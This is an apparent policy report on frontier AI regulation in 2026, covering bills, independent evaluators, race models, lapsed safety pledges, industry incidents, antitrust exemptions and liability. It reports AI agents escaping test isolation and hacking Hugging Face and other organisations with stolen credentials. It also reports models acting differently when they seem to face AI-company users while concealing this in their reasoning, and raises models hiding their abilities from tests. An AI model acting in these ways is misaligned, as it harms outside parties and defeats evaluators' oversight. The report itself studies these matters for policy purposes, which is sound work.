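| Amodei's principles | Congress and an expert agency | Government or approved testers | Agency, if risk is unacceptable or safeguards fall short | Covered from the start of training |
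| Altman and Brockman | Developers, by agreement | No tester named | Nobody named | Limits apply to capability |
| Casar and Sanders | Congress | Requires a test for superintelligence | Banned by law | Development itself is banned or paused |

### How one model would fare

Suppose a developer with $2 billion of annual revenue trains a model using 10²⁷ operations and starts using it to design its next model. In tests, the model breaks into well-defended company networks. Evaluators estimate a 2 per cent chance that it will contribute to a cyberattack that does $20 billion of damage within a year. The model has never tried to escape, and the company has not released it.

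Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside evaluator would probably discover the hacking ability. The evaluator might pay less attention to the model's work on its successor, but Trahan's audits of AI-led research would help to close that gap. It is less clear what a federal agency could do with an alarming report. The act would at least let state courts suspend the model, while Anthropic's draft would forbid them from doing so.

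An evaluator could find the same ability under Anthropic's draft, but the Commerce Department would have trouble blocking the model. A 2 per cent chance of $20 billion in damage is an expected loss of $400 million, well below the $1 billion threshold. If the judge counted the full $20 billion, the model would exceed the threshold, but the department would still have to persuade the judge that a 2 per cent chance was a foreseeable, near-term risk.

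The draft could also fail to cover a more certain danger. If evaluators proved that a model would contribute to 40 deaths and $800 million of damage, the harm would fall below both thresholds. Automated research is not one of the dangers that justify blocking, so the developer could also keep using the model to build its successor until a listed danger became imminent.

Amodei's principles would apply to the model earliest. The developer would have to assess it before training and again before using it internally. Evaluators inside the company could see what researchers were doing with it. The agency could block the model for inadequate safeguards without predicting a particular attack. Even if the agency allowed internal use, the developer would have to wait before using the model to improve the next one.

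The developer might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. If the law applied only to gains of at least five points on Epoch's index, three successive models that each gained four points would add 12 points, about ten months of progress at the recent rate, without any wait. Congress could close this loophole by measuring each gain from the last model that had completed a waiting period. A model that hid its abilities during tests would be harder to detect under any of these rules.

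### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator needs enough access to check what a company says. In September, Amodei proposed that evaluators work inside frontier developers and compare their training and safeguards with their promises, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Six METR researchers have worked with Anthropic in this way since mid-October, Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports.

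These evaluators still see less than employees do. Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have withheld full access partly to protect their intellectual property. Access to people may matter more than access to files. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. Auditors need to question the staff who know which documents matter.

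Close contact can also make evaluators reluctant to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls Amodei's arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating evaluators is a partial remedy. In bank supervision, which Amodei cites as a model, American supervisors rotate the examiners in charge of large banks every few years.

Money creates a more direct conflict. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. If each evaluator has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, a developer that can hire five and publish only the best result has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one pass.

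Independent funding can make audits more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment with factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Normally, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Auditors became far less likely to report a polluting factory as compliant, and factories cut their pollution. Frontier models are much harder to measure than factory smoke, but a regulator could assign and pay AI evaluators in the same way.

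Evaluators also need to be free to publish unfavourable findings. Anthropic says it cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but it can redact material that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security. Chiodo thinks this gives the company too much control. An investor writing in Financial Express suggests that an independent security expert, rather than the developer, decide what to withhold, and that the public version still include the evaluator's conclusion and the reason for each redaction.

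Technical skill is harder to secure because evaluators and developers compete for the same experts. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. The field is also small, and Hot Air complains that many AI safety organisations share funders, founders and personal ties with Anthropic. Such ties do not prove bias, but a regulator could require evaluators to disclose them and bar any evaluator with a financial stake.

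### Can evaluators keep pace?

Evaluators already struggle to keep up with frontier models. A yearly audit like the one Illinois will require could miss several record-setting models. Evaluators inside a company can start work during training, which saves time, but they still need tests that reveal what the model can do.

Models can also behave differently depending on who appears to be using them. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing the apparent identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The written reasoning of older models sometimes mentioned the user's apparent identity. The reasoning of newer models does not, so evaluators have more trouble detecting the change in behaviour.

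Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when the model does not appear to recognise that it is being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that such samples do not help evaluators anticipate problems that have not yet occurred. Checks on a company's conduct are more dependable because they do not rely on how the model behaves. An evaluator can find out who has access to a model's parameters, or whether the company delayed a training run as promised. For the next few years, regulators will probably have better evidence about whether developers follow their procedures than about whether those procedures are enough.

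### State powers and the new Congress

The fight over preemption, where federal law displaces state law, could decide whether any of these proposals passes. Developers want one set of rules for the whole country. According to *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI's chief strategist calls the state-by-state approach "reverse federalism", and the company's president helps fund a political group trying to override state AI laws.

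Safety advocates fear that Congress would replace state laws with a weaker federal law and then fail to update it. Anthropic's draft would make this worse, because it would override state laws and prevent the Commerce Department from strengthening the federal rules. Amodei now supports floor preemption, under which states could set stricter rules than the federal ones in most areas. Companies would then still have to meet the rules of the strictest large state, which they want to avoid.

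Mowshowitz would let Congress override state laws on everyday matters such as deepfakes and child safety but leave states free to regulate frontier models. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would instead preserve state child-safety laws and displace those on catastrophic risk. His approach makes more sense if only states are likely to act quickly on new dangers, while a single federal rule makes more sense if it comes with an expert agency that can revise it.

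The FRONTIER Act will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with majorities that Lau and colleagues put at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democratic control improves the chances of Trahan's rewrite and of a law that leaves states free to go further. The House also has a new AI safety caucus with members from both parties.

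Democrats will still need Republican support. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome delaying tactics in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, which is 31 more representatives and 11 more senators than the Democrats have. Democratic leaders also disagree about whether to create a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee chairs oppose it because they want to keep control of the subject.

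Incident reporting and independent audits are the most likely to be adopted, because developers already accept some of both. A federal power to block models is less likely before 2029 unless Trump supports it or a serious accident changes his party's position. States could act sooner. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and any of them could copy the audits in Illinois or go further by giving officials the power to stop a dangerous model.

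## Will competing developers keep paying for safety work?

A federal power to block models is unlikely before 2029, so American safety work depends for now on what developers choose to pay for. They have good commercial reasons to fund work that customers notice, such as preventing agents from deleting files or leaking data, but less reason to fund precautions that mainly protect people who aren't customers or that delay a model while rivals catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI did delay or cancel valuable work in the second half of 2026, mostly after accidents. That restraint may not last, because neither company can be sure the other is equally careful.

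### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team whose capability minus *s* is highest. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

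The simplest case has a leader and one follower, who both know the size of the lead, *D*. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the team dislikes losing. This ranges from 0, if the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, if it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

The follower can overtake only by cutting its safety to just below *s* − *D*. That gives it a chance of about *s* − *D* of a safe victory. If it lets the leader win instead, the outcome is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it. The follower therefore holds back as long as

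s − D ≤ (1 − e)s

which simplifies to

s ≤ D/e

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an *e* of 0.8, it chooses a safety level of 0.25, which leaves a 75 per cent chance of disaster. These numbers are only illustrative, but close competition can be dangerous because a leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller or its rival hates losing more.

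### Adding an enforced minimum

The original model has no regulator. The following extension adds one, and is not a result from the 2013 paper. Suppose a regulator enforces a minimum safety level, *m*, on both teams. If the leader chooses *m* + *D*, the follower would have to go below the legal minimum to overtake it. The leader can therefore choose

s = the larger of D/e and m + D, up to a maximum of 1

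With the minimum safety level, *m*, at 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls from 75 to 30 per cent. The leader exceeds the minimum because it can now use its whole lead for extra precautions.

| Lead (*D*) | Dislike of losing (*e*) | Safety with no minimum | Minimum of 0.3 | Minimum of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
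| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.8 | 1 |

The minimum helps most when the teams are close together and hate losing, but a weak minimum can be useless, as in the third row, where the leader would choose 0.5 anyway.

The rule has to apply to both teams. If only the leader had to meet a minimum safety level of 0.5 and it did no more than that, the follower could win with a level just under 0.3. The world would be slightly safer than with no rule, but the leader would lose the race and so have a strong reason to oppose the rule.

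### Why real developers might be more careful

The model assumes a single race with one winner, in which each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. The extension also assumes that a regulator can measure safety perfectly. In reality, some safety work makes a product better, and careless developers can lose customers, staff, investors or lawsuits.

Real developers also compete over many generations of models, which can make caution profitable. Suppose two developers each earn 3 units of profit per generation if both are careful and 2 if both rush. A developer that rushes while its rival is careful earns 5 for that generation, but both rush from then on. If the race has an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each generation, staying careful earns an average total of 15 units and rushing earns 13. If the chance is only 50 per cent, staying careful earns 6 and rushing earns 7.

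Voluntary restraint is therefore likely to weaken as developers approach recursive self-improvement, because a single generation could then decide the race. Restraint also depends on developers noticing when a rival rushes. In the 80 per cent case, a developer would earn 15.4 by rushing if its rival took two generations to notice, slightly more than by staying careful.

Developers know more about each other's capabilities than about their precautions. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company has started publishing its models' perplexity scores, hoping to create a shared measure of progress. But Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams may take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. Publishing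 such scores could make the race more dangerous unless developers can also check each other's safeguards.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

A safety framework is a minimum standard of safety that a developer sets for itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally sorted models into AI Safety Levels. A level 2 model might explain how to make a biological weapon, but no more reliably or fully than a web search, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), a Spanish-language account of a Bloomberg article. A level 3 model could significantly help someone who has basic technical knowledge to make one. If Anthropic could not apply the level 3 safeguards immediately, it had to take temporary measures such as weakening the model or postponing its release.

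In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Amodei delayed the release for further tests, even though rivals were about to launch models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He called the delay "painful", though it took the team less than a week to conclude that the model was less capable than it had feared.

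A year later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to the race model, in which the size of a leader's lead limits how much safety work it can do. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

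These changes are strong evidence against relying on voluntary pledges. Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety, yet it removed its most expensive promise when competitors were close.

### The Hugging Face intrusion and the pauses of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

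Altman said the intrusion forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the request. Staff are hard to replace and can leave for a rival, which gives them some power to punish careless employers.

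Other developers then disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Rivals and regulators therefore cannot count on hearing about such incidents promptly.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September after several security incidents. In one, an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after its own researchers raised concerns. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters'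 *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Anthropic took its largest step in November, when it postponed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was too slow. The company also plans to wait 14 days after training an advanced model before using it in research on future models. It had already delayed the full internal use of one frontier model, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

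Most of what outsiders know about these steps comes from the companies.

| Step | Who reported it | What outsiders can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | OpenAI | METR investigated the July intrusion, but the length and cost of the pauses rest on OpenAI's word |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | *The Wall Street Journal* and OpenAI | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, in November |
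| Anthropic's six-week delay | Amodei | METR's researchers inside the company are in a position to check |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Amodei | Nothing yet, because it is a planned trial |
| Dozens of Anthropic's technical staff moved to safety and security, with over 100 to follow | Amodei | An evaluator with access to staff could check |
| More than 18,000 security issues fixed at Anthropic | Amodei | The count means little without the severity of each issue |

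According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. This estimate is METR's main published finding about Anthropic, so there is better outside evidence that the company's development has accelerated than that its safeguards have kept up.

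### How well the race model fits

The six-week delay is hard to explain with the basic model. At the recent rate, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points on Epoch's index, twice Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in the August figures. By November the two companies were level, and in the model a developer with no lead takes no precautions.

Anthropic may have expected to lose less than six weeks of progress from the delay. OpenAI had just had pauses of its own, and Anthropic could keep improving its existing models while it postponed the next one. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. One day's price rise is weak evidence that shareholders do not always treat caution as a loss.

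The 14-day wait fits the model better. It is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require, and it would allow up to 26 rounds of self-improvement a year instead of four to six. A developer can accept a longer delay when its rivals face the same one, as in the extended model.

OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost". The pause may have set OpenAI back only modestly, since it replaced the shelved model in November, at most two months after the planned release. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thinks Anthropic should be judged by its actions rather than its essays. In a post that Common Dreams quoted, he wrote that its lobbying was consistent with wanting as little democratic oversight as possible.

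The events of 2026 support limited optimism. Developers will give up weeks of progress after an accident frightens their staff and the public. Anthropic's delay is the main example of a company acting without an accident of its own that season, and even that delay followed months of bad publicity for the whole industry. Nothing so far indicates that a developer would give up several months while a rival continued at full speed.

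### Making safety work harder to cut

A developer can quickly reverse a pause or move engineers back to product work. Safety work is more durable when it has a protected budget. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received its full share. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported that Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

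An outside auditor could make such a promise more credible by checking each quarter how much computing the safety teams had used. The cost of that computing would be large enough to tempt a company to cut it. At the rate Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026, 5 per cent of its computing and infrastructure bill would be about $900 million a year.

Someone also needs the power to stop a model's release. In 2024, OpenAI gave a board committee the authority to delay a launch, and the White House Accord promises board committees at all six companies. Such a veto is more credible if its holders' pay doesn't depend on sales and the company must record its reasons for overruling them. At Anthropic, the decision to delay Claude 3.7 Sonnet was made by Amodei, the chief executive, who was also responsible for raising money. He chose caution, but a company should not have to rely on its chief executive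 to do that.

A safety case gives the people with a veto something to judge. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to show that serious harm is unlikely, whereas in an ordinary test the evaluator has to find a problem. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument:

- The model is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
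- Safeguards would stop the model even if it tried to cause one.
- The model could cause a catastrophe but can be trusted not to.
- AI advisers that have earned trust judge the model to be safe.

The first argument is becoming harder to make now that models can break into real companies, so developers increasingly have to rely on safeguards. Suppose a developer claims that its agents will not break into outside systems during tests. It shows that the test environment fails to contain an agent in one run in 1,000, and that a monitor misses one escape in ten. If the failures are independent, an undetected escape happens once in 10,000 runs. Over 141,000 runs, the number Anthropic reviewed, that would mean about 14 undetected escapes.

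A reviewer would also ask whether the failures are independent. A single wrong setting might both connect the test environment to the internet and switch off the monitor. The developer writes the safety case, so it may overlook weaknesses like this or have reason to play them down. Altman supports safety cases but says they and monitoring have significant costs, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026). None of the three American state laws on frontier AI requires a safety case.

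Industry bodies can spread some of the cost of safety work. The best known is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It runs a fund for independent safety research and a voluntary agreement to share information (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Members have published few details of how the sharing works. The forum helps when every member benefits from knowing something, such as a new way to steal a model. It does much less to solve the race problem, because it cannot penalise a member that cuts its precautions, and because xAI and the Chinese developers do not belong to it.

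### When competitors can cooperate on safety

Antitrust law limits what developers can do to solve the race problem themselves. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. American courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the justification. These include price-fixing and, usually, agreements to limit output.

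Most sharing of safety information is unlikely to break the law if developers leave out prices, costs and product plans. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. But legal uncertainty still discourages cooperation. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, reports that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other developers directly. Waiting for legal review can put busy researchers off.

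Agreeing to slow down is legally much riskier than slowing down alone. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a developer may pause on its own, as Anthropic did, because the law applies only to agreements. If several developers promised each other to pause, a court could treat the promise as an illegal limit on output. Commitments, notice to rivals, verification and penalties for leaving would make a pause work, but they would also prove that an agreement existed.

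Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a compromise in which each developer would sign a separate contract with the same auditor. The auditor would test their models and trigger pauses when one proved dangerous. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

Developers cannot rely on safety as a defence if an agreement between them is challenged under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards frontier AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in the agreement. But a company that lost could owe three times the damages it caused, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials did not. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow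 down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same, but because of this legal risk its lawyers would have good reason to advise against putting that in a contract.

### What the Schiff and Banks exemption would change

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let developers share information or help each other in good faith to deal with serious AI security risks. These include theft of models by hostile states, help with weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and self-improvement that could lead to any of these.

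The bill would also allow developers to agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI. They would first have to tell the Justice Department which risk they wanted to reduce and what they planned to restrict, but they would not need its approval.

To claim the protection in a lawsuit, the developers would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only for security, and that no more than an insubstantial part of the agreement served another purpose. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase security risks overall. The bill's protection for sharing information explicitly excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets and exchanging price data.

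The hardest question for a court would be whether developers made an agreement for safety or for profit. Suppose three developers agree to wait 60 days before using new models to build their successors. Each saves money on training and can sell its existing models for longer before a better one appears. The agreement reduces a real risk and makes the companies richer. Their case would be stronger if they spent the time on safety work that an auditor could check, and weak if they raised prices during the wait.

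The bill would keep the developers' notices from the public. That would protect sensitive security details, but it would also stop customers and smaller rivals from learning why a product was late. Congress could require a short public summary that doesn't reveal how an attack worked.

A House amendment from June 2026, proposed by the Republican Bob Latta, would protect companies that exchange information to coordinate a delay, but it doesn't expressly protect the agreement to delay, as the Senate bill does. It would require notice to the FTC as well as the attorney general, and either could seek a court order against companies that acted in bad faith.

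The exemption has support from both parties. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors for the House version. Earlier in the year, senators also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, at least for a time (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The separate Schiff and Banks bill will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

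If it became law, developers could write a minimum level of safety into a contract, with inspections and financial penalties for breaking it. This would supply much of what voluntary pledges lack, but the contract would bind only the companies that signed it. On the August figures, Moonshot would have caught up with the American leaders if they had paused for four and a half months, so the signatories would probably agree only to short pauses. A law that required every developer in the country to stop at a certain point would also bind an American rival that refused to sign, and it would remove the antitrust problem because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring.

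## Can liability and insurance make developers bear the cost of harm?

Tort law, which lets people sue for harm that others cause them, applies to any developer a court can reach, even one that has not signed a safety agreement with its rivals. It gives developers a good financial reason to prevent moderate harm that victims can trace to a particular model. It does much less to prevent catastrophes, because no company could pay for the damage. Compulsory insurance could close part of that gap, but insurers currently offer AI developers very little cover.

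### How liability changes a developer's choices

Suppose a developer is deciding how carefully to contain its agents during tests. The figures are invented.

| Precautions | Cost per year | Expected harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Isolated test environment | $10 million | $50 million | $60 million |
| Isolation and constant monitoring | $30 million | $20 million | $50 million |
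| Isolation, monitoring and human approval of every action | $80 million | $10 million | $90 million |

A developer that never pays for harm has no financial reason to take precautions. If liability makes it expect to pay for all the harm, it will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Here it will choose isolation and monitoring, which have the lowest total cost. Adding monitoring costs $20 million and prevents $30 million of harm, but adding human approval as well would cost another $50 million and prevent only $10 million.

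Under negligence, a developer pays only if it was careless. The American judge Learned Hand gave a simple test in 1947, under which a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the loss *L*:

B < P × L

A developer that isolated its agents but did not monitor them would fail this test. One that did both would pass and owe nothing for the remaining $20 million of harm, whereas under strict liability it would have to pay for that harm.

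In theory, negligence and strict liability lead a developer to take the same precautions, but they differ in how much they limit its activity. Suppose doubling its testing would bring a developer $40 million in benefits, but require another $30 million in precautions and raise expected harm by $20 million. Under negligence, a developer that takes those precautions does not pay for the harm, so it gains $10 million by expanding. Under strict liability, it also pays for the harm and would lose $10 million, so it does not expand.

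A victim suing for negligence must also show what the developer should have done differently, which is hard when the company holds the evidence and the field has few settled standards. Following common practice is not a complete defence. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losses in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, although few tugs carried them.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability for frontier AI. Courts already apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people take care. Training frontier models fits that description fairly well because only a few companies do it, but using the models is now too common to fit. A more serious objection is that developers capture only part of the benefit of their models. If they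 had to pay for all the harm, they might withhold some models that would do more good than damage.

Product liability makes a company pay for harm caused by a defect in what it sells. When the alleged defect is in the design, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, so the victim again needs technical evidence about what the developer could have done. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, after a 14-year-old user killed himself. The parties later settled, so no higher court ruled on whether the chatbot was a product.

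### Proving that a model caused the harm

A victim usually has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's conduct. This all-or-nothing rule works badly when AI only makes an attack more likely to succeed. Suppose criminals attack 1,000 hospitals, and 100 attacks succeed with AI when 60 would have succeeded without it. AI caused 40 of the 100 losses, but each hospital can show only a 40 per cent chance that AI caused its own. All 100 could lose in court, and the developer would pay nothing. If only 40 attacks would have succeeded without AI, the chance would be 60 per cent, and the developer could have to pay all 100 hospitals.

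Courts could instead make the developer pay 40 or 60 per cent of each loss. The California Supreme Court did something similar in 1980 for people harmed by a drug their mothers had taken. Many companies had made the drug, and the victims could not tell whose pills their mothers had used, so the court let them recover from each manufacturer according to its market share. A developer's logs may show who used a hosted model and how, but nobody keeps such logs for an open-weight model that a criminal runs at home.

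The criminal is also a separate cause of the harm, and courts often refuse to hold a company responsible for someone else's crime unless the crime was foreseeable and the company should have guarded against it. Safety frameworks make foreseeability easier to prove, because developers must now describe in writing how they assess catastrophic misuse. The victim would still have to show that better safeguards would have stopped the criminal, who might have switched to another model.

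These problems mostly disappear when a developer's own agents cause the damage. In the Hugging Face intrusion, investigators know whose agents broke in and roughly what they did, and there was no outside criminal to blame. Liability therefore works better for harm caused by agents that escape during testing than for harm caused by customers' misuse.

### Lawsuits against American developers

The first large group of cases concerned chatbots and their users' mental health. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) counted seven new product liability suits against OpenAI that month, brought by people who said ChatGPT had caused them or their relatives psychological harm. These suits follow the usual pattern of tort law, with identifiable victims and a solvent defendant. In the main suits over dangerous capabilities, plaintiffs instead ask courts to change how developers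 work.

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. The suit relies partly on a California law, in force since January, that bars a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The law still allows other defences, including arguments about causation and foreseeability. LASST also accuses OpenAI of breaking a state computer crime law that covers people who "knowingly" enter a system without permission. OpenAI could reply that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing, and the bar on the autonomy defence does not clearly settle whether anyone did.

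LASST also has to show that the intrusion harmed it, even though the agents broke into another organisation. According to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, LASST says it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the incident. That argument has some support in a 2023 California Supreme Court ruling, which let a medical association sue under the state's unfair competition law because it had spent staff time responding to an insurer's conduct. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

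On 12 November, a coalition that includes the consumer group Public Citizen sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, reports that the coalition wants a court to bar each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its current best model. The complaint uses executives' own warnings as evidence, including Amodei's suggestion in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance AI would turn out disastrously, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

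Both suits use California's unfair competition law, which lets private groups obtain court orders but not damages, so these claims will not make developers pay for harm even if they succeed. Congress has not created a power to block models, and the plaintiffs are trying to get one from a judge. A judge is more likely to order a specific precaution, such as better containment of agents, than to decide how capable a model may be.

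State governments have broader powers. Florida sued OpenAI in June, mainly over harm to children, and in September asked the court to stop the company developing new models without outside oversight. Florida's motion cites the agents' intrusions into Hugging Face, Ruby Gems and an Australian government website that held health information, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). The motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. Hindustan Times reports that they want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values.

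### Europe's new product rules

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims bring fault-based claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a proven fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law therefore still governs fault-based claims.

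The EU revised its Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products placed on the market after that date, and they explicitly treat software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it took care. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is probably right. A criminal's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim if a defect also contributed to the harm.

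The revised directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data that people do not use for work. Only individuals can claim. If an AI agent wrecked a company's servers, the company would need another legal basis for its claim, so the directive does little about the kind of intrusion that alarmed developers in 2026. Manufacturers can also escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of models with unexpected abilities will probably use this defence often, although member states may remove it for some products.

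### When the harm is larger than the company

The economist Steven Shavell described a basic limit of liability in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company cannot pay more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $2 trillion of harm. The expected loss to society is

0.01 × $2 trillion = $20 billion

A developer worth $500 billion would go bankrupt before paying most of the claims, so it expects to lose at most

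0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion

Now suppose an $8 billion precaution would remove the risk entirely. Society would gain $12 billion on balance, but the developer would lose $3 billion, so it has no financial reason to take the precaution. It would also gain nothing from reducing the possible harm from $2 trillion to $1 trillion, because either amount would bankrupt it. Weil, writing in Noema, likewise calls direct liability ineffective against risks too large to insure.

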